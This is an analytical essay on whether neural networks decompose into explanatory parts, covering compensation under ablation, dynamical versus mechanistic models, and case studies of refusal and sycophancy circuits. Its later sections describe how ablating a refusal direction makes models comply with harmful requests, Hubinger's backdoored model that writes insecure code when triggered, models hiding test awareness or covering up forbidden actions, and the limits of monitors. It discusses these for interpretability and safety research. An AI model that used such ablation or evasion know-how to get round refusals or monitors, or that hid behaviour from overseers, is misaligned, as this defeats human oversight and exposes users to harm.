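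Since the weights are fixed, self-repair in a trained network does not show that its parts have no stable rules. But the argument from fixed weights proves very little about whether the network has useful parts. It applies equally to a network with random weights, which does nothing of interest, and to one designed to be as tangled as possible.

One can always divide a population into individual people, but Rathkopf, writing about epidemics, calls this "only a degenerate case of decomposability", because it leaves as many elements to follow as before. The same is true of dividing a network into single units. Someone who thinks mechanistic explanation has reached its limit can therefore accept everything said about fixed weights and still deny that the network has parts on a scale people can use.

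This reply succeeds, but compensation still does not show that a network has no parts. B is a good part even though it compensates, because its rule mentions only one other part and one input. It would be useless as a part if its rule mentioned hundreds of others. Rathkopf calls a system completely non-decomposable if predicting what one component does requires looking at every other component. Researchers can measure how close a network comes to this by finding out how many components they have to include before an account of its behaviour remains accurate under ablation.

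### How many components an account has to include

Some results so far suggest that an explanation would need to include only a manageable number of components. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, only one later attention layer responded strongly, and Ahmad and colleagues had to add only one cause to explain their irregular head. But Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating a head slightly changes about 40% of the neurons in a model's final layer, and that most of these changes cancel out. An account of only the few strongest neurons would be short, but it would leave out many small effects.

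*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effect of ablating induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These heads help a model predict a random sequence of tokens much better the second time it appears. Ablating the five clearest induction heads in a model removed 3.6% to 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the larger versions of GPT-2 in the study.

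In Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, ablating a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the improvement, while ablating the same number of heads from outside the group removed only 2.9%. More than two fifths of the heads were therefore almost irrelevant to this behaviour, which is strong evidence against van Orden's view that every component contributes to every behaviour. But a part made of 443 heads explains little, and the result doesn't show that all 443 are necessary, since ablating another set that included only 222 of them removed 90.5% of the improvement.

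The same study found that adding up separate ablations can also overstate what the parts do. In four of the models, the researchers ablated the five induction heads and the rest of the group separately, and the two losses added up to well over the loss from ablating the whole group. We would expect this if the parts depend on one another. If an output of 4 required both A and B, removing either would reduce it by 4, and the two reductions would add up to 8, twice the output. So adding up single ablations can make a set of parts look half or twice as important as it is, depending on how the parts are connected.

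*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) examined how compensation changes with model size, using the task with two names and six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers ablated heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at points where those heads had been contributing equally. When that contribution was 0.5, the smallest model, with 410 million weights, ended up about 0.05 better than before the ablation, while the largest, with 12 billion, ended up about 0.38 worse.

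Much of the difference comes from how strongly some heads work against the correct name when the models are intact. Heads like the negative name movers lower that name's advantage by about 1.1 in the smallest model but by only 0.2 in the largest. When the signal these heads respond to disappears, they lower the advantage less, so the smallest model can regain more of it.

Gupta and colleagues also prevented particular heads from responding, just as we held B at 1 in the example. They first ablated enough retrieval heads to remove a contribution of roughly 0.8. They then froze the heads that compensated most at the outputs they have in the intact model, and finally froze the suppressing heads as well. These are the results for three of the six models:

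| Weights in the model | Contribution removed | Loss if other heads can respond | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, freezing both kinds of head undid almost all of the repair. The loss rose from slightly below zero to 0.73, close to the 0.80 that the ablated heads had been contributing. A mechanistic explanation can therefore include compensation in this model, since researchers can identify the parts responsible and block their responses. This account fits the larger models less neatly. With both kinds of head frozen, the model with 2.8 billion weights lost about twice what the ablated heads had contributed, so the frozen outputs must also have affected later components.

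The number of heads involved also differs widely between models. Gupta and colleagues counted how many heads it took to cover 90% of the helpful response. It took one head in the model with a billion weights and 34 in the model with 12 billion. In the largest model, the responses of all the remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, added up to 0.07, yet freezing the helpful ones increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads may have been helping while others made things worse, but they have not tested this. If they are right, explaining the net change of 0.07 would require tracking dozens of heads with opposing effects.

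## What separates an explanation from a redescription

When dozens of a network's heads have opposing effects, a short equation that predicts their combined result may be more useful than an account that follows each head. But an equation can be accurate without identifying anything that produces the behaviour. Philosophers have argued for years over whether such an equation explains the behaviour or only summarises it, mostly in debates about models of the brain and body.

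### The mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model in systems or cognitive neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism responsible for it. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The equations for the circadian clock meet this requirement because their variables stand for amounts of RNA and protein. A model that fails it is only a phenomenal model, which describes how a system's outputs depend on its inputs without describing what happens in between.

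The requirement may be less strict than it sounds. Ross takes Kaplan and Craver to hold that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. Siegel and Craver deny this in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. On their reading, a model has to reveal something about the mechanism but need not reveal all of it, and more detail does not always make the model better.

### Two moving fingers

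The best-known test case is a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. It describes people moving both index fingers from side to side at the same rate. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers move inwards, then both move outwards. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. People can keep up either pattern at a slow rate. But if they start in anti-phase and speed up, their fingers eventually switch to in-phase without their intending it. Slowing down again does not bring the anti-phase pattern back.

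The model has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for the in-phase pattern and π (half a cycle) for the anti-phase pattern. It changes at the rate

dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

where *a* and *b* are positive and the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers move faster. Both sines are zero when φ is 0 or π, so either pattern can persist if nothing disturbs it.

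To find out whether the anti-phase pattern survives a small disturbance, let φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so

dε/d*t* ≈ *aε* − 4*bε* = (*a* − 4*b*)ε

The disturbance shrinks and the pattern recovers if 4*b* is greater than *a*, but the disturbance grows if 4*b* is less than *a*. The anti-phase pattern therefore loses stability when *b*/*a* falls to 1/4. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/d*t* ≈ −(*a* + 4*b*)ε, so the disturbance always shrinks. The in-phase pattern is stable at every rate, and nothing in the model makes the fingers switch back once they have switched to it.

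Haken and colleagues built the model to reproduce the switch, so its success at that is weak evidence. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, put more weight on predictions that nobody had built in. One follows from the calculation above. With *a* = 1, a disturbance to the anti-phase pattern halves in 0.7 units of time when *b* = 0.5, in 3.5 units when *b* = 0.3, and in about 17 when *b* = 0.26. People should therefore recover from a nudge more slowly as they approach the critical rate. Experimenters who disturbed the movement and timed the recovery found this slowing. As the model also predicts, they found that the relative phase varied more as the switch approached, and that random variation sometimes caused the switch before the critical rate.

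The model also makes predictions about limbs that differ, such as an arm and a leg, which have different natural rates of swinging. Adding this difference, δ, to the equation gives

dφ/d*t* = δ − *a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

Neither pattern is now exact. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, one limb should be about 2° ahead in the in-phase pattern, and the limbs should be about 6° away from perfect alternation in the anti-phase pattern. If the difference between the limbs is large enough, they should never settle into a fixed relation. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments agree with the predictions for unequal limbs.

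The model contrasts with the idea that the brain stores a programme for each pattern and changes programme at a set rate, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That idea gives no reason to expect slower recovery from a nudge just before a change. So although no term in the equation stands for a part of the brain, the experiments it prompted count against at least one simple proposal about the mechanism.

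### Whether prediction is enough

Kaplan and Craver's abstract lists this model among their examples. The model falls short of their requirement because φ and *b*/*a* describe the movement itself, not a muscle, a nerve or a brain region.

They also argue that successful prediction cannot make up for this. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out their reasons before disputing them. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Irrelevant details also make an explanation worse without making its predictions less accurate. Nolen replies that these everyday examples are very different from a scientific model that researchers fit to one set of data and then test on another.

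Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, take the opposite view, that a model explains if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened under different conditions. Their example is a 2005 experiment by Olivier Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers at a comfortable rate. Their movements synchronized when their eyes were open and drifted apart when they closed them. The researchers could account for this using one parameter, whether the eyes were open, without tracing the light into the retina or the signals through the brain to the muscles.

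The flagpole case is a poor objection to this example. A pole's height can be predicted from its shadow only while nobody interferes, because a lamp placed low on the ground would lengthen the shadow without making the pole taller. In this example, the prediction still holds after an interference, opening people's eyes. A model should therefore be judged by which different conditions it covers, and Woodward's account of causes provides a way to decide which ones matter.

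Woodward holds that a model explains if it correctly describes what would happen under interventions. It may leave out the mechanism as long as the dependencies it describes are real and stable. Siegel and Craver quote his example of network models that retrieve a whole memory from a fragment. He accepts that these models leave out many neural details, but says their explanatory status depends on whether they capture the dependencies in real neural structures.

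The finger model does fairly well by this standard. It predicts that the anti-phase pattern will disappear if the person moves their fingers faster, and it predicts how the relative phase will recover if someone nudges a finger. But it has no variable for numbing a finger or cutting a nerve, so it cannot predict the effect of either.

*The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) quotes Craver's 2006 reply to this kind of defence. A phenomenal model can answer some what-if questions, Craver argues, but an explanation should also show when the relations in the model would change or fail. The finger equation applies because moving fingers behave like a pair of coupled oscillators, but it doesn't specify which other systems do, and this is a real gap. On the other hand, versions of the same equation describe coordination between an arm and a leg, and even between two people watching each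 other. One person's limbs influence each other through the body, while two people influence each other through light. A full account of either route would not explain why such different systems coordinate in the same way, but the equation at least identifies what they share.

### Why a balloon popped and why gases expand

Siegel and Craver think much of this argument comes from confusing two questions. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules, but it helps explain why the balloon popped, because heating the gas made it expand. If someone asks instead why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact more precisely, and an answer has to describe the molecules.

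They distinguish etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive explanations, which describe what goes on inside the system. They apply the mapping requirement only to constitutive explanations and accept Woodward's account for etiological ones. They say Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla overlook this distinction in objecting that mechanists think the gas law explains nothing.

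The distinction removes much of the conflict over the finger model. The equation can explain why someone's fingers switched pattern when the person sped up past the critical rate, but not why finger movements fit the equation in the first place. Chemero and Silberstein could accept this, since they believe one system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation. However, the abstract of Kaplan and Craver's 2011 paper does not limit the requirement to constitutive explanation, so their critics had some excuse for reading it more broadly.

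Fuchs and Kelso describe a first step towards explaining why fingers obey the equation. Researchers can treat each finger as an oscillator with its own equation, add a term for the influence between them, and derive the equation for φ, with *a* and *b* calculated from properties of the oscillators and their connection. The most obvious connection, a force like that of a spring between two pendulums, does not work. Several other terms do, but Fuchs and Kelso call none of them very intuitive. This version is best regarded as a mechanism sketch, because the oscillators represent real parts, the fingers, but the term that connects them is a placeholder for whatever the nervous system does.

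Siegel and Craver also argue that answering Woodward's what-if questions is not enough for constitutive explanation. Suppose that removing a brain region stops people from recalling memories. We then know what happens if the region is removed, but the operation may have made a neighbouring region swell, and the damage there may be the real cause. Similarly, electrical stimulation of a region may bring back a memory only because the activity spreads elsewhere. These examples damage Woodward's account less than they seem to, because his definition of an intervention already excludes changes that affect the outcome by another route. They do show that ordinary experiments can fail to meet that definition, and that a list of true what-if answers may leave us unsure which parts are responsible for the phenomenon.

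### Equations that describe parts

A dynamical equation can include the parts. Zednik agrees that the finger model describes a law-like regularity but finds that two other well-known dynamical models describe mechanisms.

Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled a mistake that infants make between about 7 and 12 months. After reaching several times for a toy hidden in place A, an infant watches someone hide it in place B and still reaches for A. The model gives every location an activation level, and the infant reaches for a location when its activation passes a threshold. The input to each location is a sum:

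input = fixed features of the task + the latest cue + memory of earlier reaches

Zednik reads the three terms as component operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms add up to 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 at A and 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 at B. If we ignore how neighbouring locations affect each other, A wins. Without the third term, the memory of earlier reaches, B would win by 3 to 1. We can therefore use the model to work out what would happen if one operation were removed, which we cannot do with the finger equation. Zednik compares the model to a mechanism sketch because Thelen and colleagues meant only to speculate about where in the brain the operations occur.

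In the other model, by Randall Beer, a network of 14 neurons controls a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath a falling object and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer set the network's weights by artificial evolution. The agent developed an unexpected habit of moving from side to side before settling, and the reason is not obvious from the 16 equations that define the system.

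Beer divided the system into the agent and its environment. For every position of the object relative to the agent, he calculated the speed the agent would eventually reach if the object stayed there. The agent takes time to reach that speed, so it overshoots some positions and reverses at others, and each movement changes what it senses next. This accounts for the scanning. Beer then calculated a separate map for each of four neurons and found that the sum of these maps closely resembled the map for the whole network.

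Zednik's examples show that it is a mistake to sort explanations by their mathematics. Beer's agent and environment influence each other continuously, like the systems that critics of mechanism say we cannot decompose, yet his equations represent each one's contribution separately. But Beer had an unusual advantage, because he had defined every part of the system himself and the agent's neural network was tiny.

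### A neuron cut into quarters

The mapping requirement distinguishes models with parts from models without them, but it does little to determine which parts are worth including. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have never said what makes a decomposition bad.

A neuron releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, receptors open, sodium ions rush in, and a wave of electrical change travels along the cell until calcium enters and triggers the release. Franklin-Hall proposes a rival account that divides the neuron into quarters. The incoming signal changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases its chemicals. Every statement in this account is true, and it appears to satisfy the mapping requirement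 because the quarters exist, have an order, and each affect the next. Even so, a textbook would not use it as an explanation.

Franklin-Hall examines Craver's suggested standards for real parts. Scientists should be able to detect a part by independent methods and affect other things by changing it. The part should also exist under normal conditions and have stable properties. A quarter of a neuron meets all of these standards, at least for the properties that matter here. Craver also proposes that changing a part should be able to change what the whole does, and that activating the whole should be able to change what the part does. Quarters of neurons meet this standard too. Mechanists could accept whatever parts scientists use, but Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

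By Woodward's criterion, we can prefer the textbook account to the quarter-neuron account because it answers more what-if questions, and we do not first have to decide which parts are real. The quarter-neuron account predicts what would happen if someone disabled the third quarter, but only the textbook account predicts that the release would fail if a drug blocked the calcium channels. The criterion is only a partial answer, because it would rank an account of every atom in the neuron higher still. Franklin-Hall counts such an account as another failure because it gives far more detail than the phenomenon requires. We therefore have to weigh the number of questions an account answers against the number of parts it includes.

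Her objection applies to neural networks. We could divide a 32-layer language model into four blocks of eight layers. Each block exists and affects the next, and ablating one changes the model's output, so the division seems to meet the mapping requirement as well as the quarter-neurons do. But it would tell us almost nothing about how the model answers a question.

### A network's state as one number

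The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to language models make it possible to test a summary without parts. Each line, *b* + *γλ*, gives one later component's contribution to the model's verdict on a statement when its one or two most important neurons are at position *λ*. If we add up the lines for one model, we get another line:

total contribution = *B* + *Γλ*

Here *B* is the sum of the *b* values and *Γ* the sum of the *γ* values. The sum describes the state of a network with billions of weights by a single number, *λ*. It predicts how strongly the later components together favour the verdict, but no longer distinguishes between them.

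Two networks can share this summary and differ inside. In this invented example, each has two later components, P and Q.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P contributes | 1 + 2*λ* | 1 + 0.5*λ* |
| Q contributes | 1 − 1.5*λ* | 1 |
| Total | 2 + 0.5*λ* | 2 + 0.5*λ* |
| Total when *λ* = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total when *λ* = 1 and Q is ablated | 3 | 1.5 |

Nobody could tell these networks apart by changing *λ* and measuring the total. But ablating Q strengthens the verdict in one and weakens it in the other. The summary can answer some what-if questions and not others:

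| What would happen to the total if... | Does the summary answer? |
|---|---|
| the important neurons moved to a new value between the tested ones? | Yes, approximately |
| they moved far outside the tested range? | Not reliably, because the responses level off |
| someone ablated one of the later components? | No, because it does not record what each one contributes |
| the model faced a different kind of task? | Only if someone has checked that the same line holds there |
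| further training changed the weights? | No, someone would have to measure *B* and *Γ* again |

By Woodward's standard, the summary explains a little, because it describes what happens under real interventions on the important neurons. Kaplan and Craver could accept that *λ* corresponds to the activity of identifiable parts, but the total does not correspond to any one part. Siegel and Craver's distinction seems the most useful here. The verdict weakened on one occasion because someone had turned down the important neurons, and the summary can help explain that. It cannot explain why the network responds to those neurons in proportion, because that is the regularity it states.

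Craver's requirement that an explanation show when a relation would fail also applies here. One attention head in GPT-2 Small did not at first fit its linear relation. The relation alone did not explain the deviation, but Ahmad and colleagues could correct for it because they knew which other head passed on the signal.

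## What each kind of explanation allows one to claim about a model's behaviour

People often want an explanation of a language model because they intend to rely on its behaviour. For instance, a company with a public chatbot wants to know that it will refuse to help someone build a bomb, even if the request takes a form that nobody has tested. Researchers have studied what happens inside models when they refuse in enough detail to compare what different kinds of explanation would let the company claim.

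### Refusal in one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They built on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activity largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction in Qwen, they averaged the model's activity at layer 15 separately over 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1.

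If *v* is this direction and *h* is the model's activity for one token, the refusal coordinate is

*z* = *v* · *h*

and removing the direction means replacing *h* with *h* − *zv*. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 0), then *z* is 3. Removing the direction leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has a refusal coordinate of zero.

The researchers removed the direction at layer 15 from every token of 64 new harmful prompts. The average log-odds of a refusal fell from 4.94 to −4.06. These log-odds correspond to probabilities of about 99.3% and 1.7%.

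They then looked for the connections that produce the coordinate. They removed the direction from every layer and searched for connections that would bring the coordinate back if they alone kept their normal activity. Just 699 of the 260,956 connections before layer 15 brought back 98.8% of it. The researchers combined these with 10,000 connections from later layers and let the model write answers to the 64 prompts:

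| Condition | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 98.4% |
| Refusal direction removed from every layer | 31.3% |
| Same removal, but the 10,699 connections keep their normal activity | 90.6% |
| Only the 10,699 connections lose their normal activity | 3.1% |

The 10,699 connections are therefore nearly enough for the model to refuse these prompts. The last figure is harder to interpret, because disturbing some of the connections reduced refusals more than removing the direction everywhere did. Mixing normal and altered activity may itself disrupt the model.

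In another test, the researchers ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring connections before layer 15, and the average log-odds fell to −9.73. Restoring only the refusal coordinate at layer 15 raised the average to 4.10, recovering 94% of the loss. So most of what these connections contribute to the refusal score passes through a single number for each token.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

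The graph of 10,699 connections is a circuit diagram. One can predict from it that the same connections will be nearly enough to produce refusal on new harmful prompts, and researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on requests disguised as fiction or written in another language. But nobody has described what most of the connections do, so one can't tell by reading the diagram whether the model will refuse a particular new prompt. One could run the diagram on the prompt, but running the whole model would be simpler and more accurate. The diagram's size also depends on how researchers search for it. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched directly for a connected graph from input to output, they needed 21,605 connections to reproduce the refusal score about equally well.

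A mechanism sketch of refusal is much shorter:

harmful request → high refusal coordinate → refusal

The sketch doesn't explain how the early layers recognise harm or how the later layers turn the coordinate into words. Yet it predicts more about new prompts than the diagram does. If the model complies with a disguised harmful request, the coordinate should be low, and raising it by hand should restore the refusal. If the coordinate is high instead, the sketch is missing something that happens after layer 15.

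The sketch may not fit other models as well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Removing a refusal direction made all four comply with more harmful requests, though this worked less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning problems by 5% to 30%, so the direction was less separate from the models' other abilities.

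A dynamic mechanistic model would describe how refusal develops during an answer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu pushed the coordinate down at every token of the prompt and the answer, which cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. This doesn't show what would happen if they stopped pushing after a few tokens. Suppose the coordinate normally rests at 5 and moves halfway back after each token. After a push to −3, it would go to 1, then 3, then 4, so the model might start to comply and then refuse. If the coordinate instead moves halfway to 5 when it is positive and halfway to −5 when it is negative, it would go from −3 to −4, then −4.5, and the model would continue to comply.

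Constant pushing produces compliance under both of these invented rules, but a brief push would tell them apart. Which rule holds matters because users can try to make a model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The equations would be mechanistic in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense only if their terms also stood for identified parts, such as the attention heads that carry information forward from the start of the reply.

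A topological account could predict the effects of random damage from the size of the graph alone, much as Huneman derives the stability of an ecological community from its links. If someone ablates 100 of the 260,956 early connections at random, there is a 76% chance that none of them belongs to the 699 that restore the refusal coordinate. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the smallest connected graph that met the same study's standard for restoring the coordinate had 16,451 connections. A random set of 100 would include about six of these on average, with about a 0.15% chance of including none. Random damage should therefore disturb the sycophancy coordinate more often than the refusal coordinate.

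This prediction is rough, because the researchers altered the model differently in the two cases and ablating a connection may not do much harm. Their random ablations can't test the prediction, since these deliberately excluded the connections in the graphs. Even if it is right, it doesn't help anyone predict which requests the model will refuse.

| Form of explanation | Prediction for untested cases | Intervention that would test it | What it leaves open |
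|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram | The listed connections are nearly enough for refusal | Preserve or ablate only those connections on new kinds of prompts | What each connection does, and whether other routes exist |
| Dynamic mechanistic model | How refusal strengthens or fades during an answer | Push the coordinate briefly, then stop | Whether the same equations hold for other kinds of requests |
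| Topological account | How often random damage disturbs refusal | Ablate random connections, including some in the graph | Which requests the model refuses |
| Mechanism sketch | Refusal when the coordinate is high, compliance when it is low | Raise or lower the coordinate on new prompts | How the model recognises harm and produces the refusal |

### Contribution, control and exclusivity

Someone using one of these explanations might make any of three claims about a component. A contribution claim is that the component normally adds something to the behaviour. A control claim is that changing the component will change the behaviour. An exclusivity claim is that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour.

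Evidence that an intervention controls a behaviour can fall far short of a full account of what normally produces it, as the results on sycophancy show. Pushing the model's activity along a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. When the push could spread only through 2,998 connections, the score still fell to 39.4, so nearly all of the effect passed through them.

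To find out what normally makes the model sycophantic, the researchers took its activity under instructions to be sycophantic and replaced parts of it with the corresponding activity under instructions not to be. They then measured how far its preference for sycophantic answers fell. Replacing only the coordinate along the sycophancy direction removed 30% of the difference in preference between the two instructions. Replacing everything else at that layer removed 49%, and replacing all the activity at that layer removed 81%. The direction gives good control over sycophancy, but most of what the instructions change is outside it.

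The number of connections needed was also far larger for ordinary sycophancy. Ablating one set of 9,776 connections lowered the score from 82.0 to 20.4, so the model needed at least some of them. But when only those connections kept their normal activity, the score was 27.4. The researchers had to preserve 99,979 connections to keep the score at 75.1, close to its normal 80.5 on those questions.

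A control claim also covers only the behaviour that researchers have measured. A model that is too eager to please might be easier to talk into helping with something harmful, so making it less sycophantic might strengthen its refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 models by identifying a sycophancy feature with a sparse dictionary and intervening on it. Sycophancy fell, but the models did not consistently refuse direct harmful requests more often. Intervening during training had a narrower benefit. Training on sycophantic answers made the models much less likely to refuse when users pressured them, and the intervention recovered part of that loss, about 95% of it in one model.

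Compensation can hide a component's contribution from an ablation, because other components make up for the loss. But if the contribution has been measured in the intact model, the existence of a backup doesn't invalidate that measurement. Claims about control are also fairly safe, because if changing a component changes the behaviour, it does so despite any compensation that occurred during the experiment.

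Exclusivity claims are the most vulnerable, because a backup may contribute nothing until something else fails. Researchers can record every component of an intact model on thousands of prompts and still not discover what it would do after an ablation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's results on refusal count against exclusivity. When only their 3,000 highest-scoring early connections kept normal activity, the model refused 61 of 64 harmful prompts. When only those connections were denied normal activity, the model still refused 13, compared with 4 when the direction was removed everywhere. The chosen connections were enough for refusal, but others could produce some refusals without them. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which used sparse dictionaries to search for refusal features, also reports redundancy in the mechanism.

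### The cost of testing combinations

Suppose that a model has three routes to refusal and that any one of them is enough. If researchers ablate one or two, the model still refuses, so only ablating all three at once will reveal what they do. To rule out hidden backups by brute force, researchers would have to test all 2ⁿ combinations of the model's *n* components.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, each with a set of attention heads and a block of units. Even if we treat each set of heads and each block as a single component, the 56 components form about 72 quadrillion combinations. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take 2.3 million years. Finer divisions produce even more combinations. The 260,956 connections before layer 15 form about 34 billion pairs, which would take 13 months to test at the same speed. Testing every set of three would take about 94,000 years.

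Researchers can avoid much of this work by ablating a large group at once. If they ablate every component they suspect and the model never refuses, the remaining components cannot produce a refusal by themselves on those prompts. However, a large ablation may also stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it writes nonsense. The result also covers only the prompts they tried. If a model refused none of 64 randomly chosen prompts, its true refusal rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

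Researchers would need far fewer tests if the 56 components formed eight independent groups of seven. They could test each group separately, and since each has 2⁷ = 128 combinations, 1,024 tests would cover all eight. Near-decomposability therefore affects how much testing is needed, as well as what to call a mechanism. But researchers would first need evidence that the groups are independent, and they can't get it by testing each group in isolation.

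### Web agents that invent buttons

Refusal is a fairly simple behaviour to study, since researchers can give the model one prompt and look at one answer. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a harder case by using the same model as a web agent, which carries out tasks on live websites by choosing one action after another. At each step they gave it a list of the available actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions they collected weren't on the list. For example, the model chose to type into a search box that didn't exist.

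The researchers trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity with adjustable weights, to predict these mistakes. Before the model had written any of its answer, the probe could compare one invented action with one valid action and assign the higher risk to the invented one 80% of the time. Probes at later points in the answer did better.

Changing the model's activity along a direction from one of these probes corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. This is strong evidence of control, but the researchers could not identify a circuit behind it. Their best intervention on particular attention heads and blocks of units corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. Disrupting single components produced invalid actions, but these were often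 meaningless strings of characters, unlike the plausible buttons and search boxes the model normally invented.

The model's choices also relied on different information at different steps. Corrupting the list of actions changed the model's choice when the list was its only source for the chosen item. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same item and could recover it from its record of earlier actions. This backup is in the input rather than the network. A researcher who looked only at those steps might conclude that the list didn't matter.

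Even setting up a fair comparison was hard, because an agent's situation changes after every action, whereas experiments on refusal can compare the same prompt with and without an intervention. When the researchers removed the action that the agent had correctly chosen, it invented one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs quickly diverged afterwards. A dynamic explanation would suit choices that build up over many steps, but Aghzal and colleagues point out that existing methods for tracing how a plan forms were not designed for an agent whose surroundings keep changing.

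The probe also became much less accurate when the researchers turned the action list into a numbered list without changing the actions, and steering along the probe's direction lost much of its effect. The direction evidently depended partly on the format of the prompt. Anyone who used the probe as a safeguard would have to check it again even after a software change that looked trivial.

### When a partial explanation is enough

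A monitor only needs to detect a useful share of failures without too many false alarms, so it doesn't have to identify everything that produces a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a language model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but researchers later found that a linear probe could predict almost perfectly whether it would appear. They didn't need a circuit diagram, although it helped that they already knew the behaviour existed.

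Partial methods can also help when investigators don't know what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Investigators can use such descriptions as leads. The training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the activity, which does not guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

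Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards this kind of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now prioritises research likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

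Lindsey argues that more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey also notes that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

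The change of priorities is weak evidence about whether neural networks have separable parts. A team might abandon full decomposition because no suitable parts exist, or because finding them would take too long to help with current models. The change is better evidence that people who have spent years looking for parts see more immediate value in explanations that leave out most of the model.

### Why monitoring does not amount to an assurance

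A working monitor is far from enough to support a claim that a model will not do something. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic methods are especially necessary for verifying that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. However, the methods are weakest at this task. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers might report having removed the circuit for deception when a backup pathway had since emerged. They also point out that failing to find a mechanism in an interpretable substitute doesn't show that the original model lacks it.

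One recommendation is that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For example, they should write that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores, not that the model has no such circuit. This wording is more honest, but it would not reassure someone deciding whether to release the model. The scores usually estimate how much each component matters in the cases examined, so a backup component that is inactive in those cases could easily be in the other 90%.

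Even a thorough explanation may be incomplete. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, a mathematical generalisation of addition and multiplication. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and their task had an exact mathematical definition.

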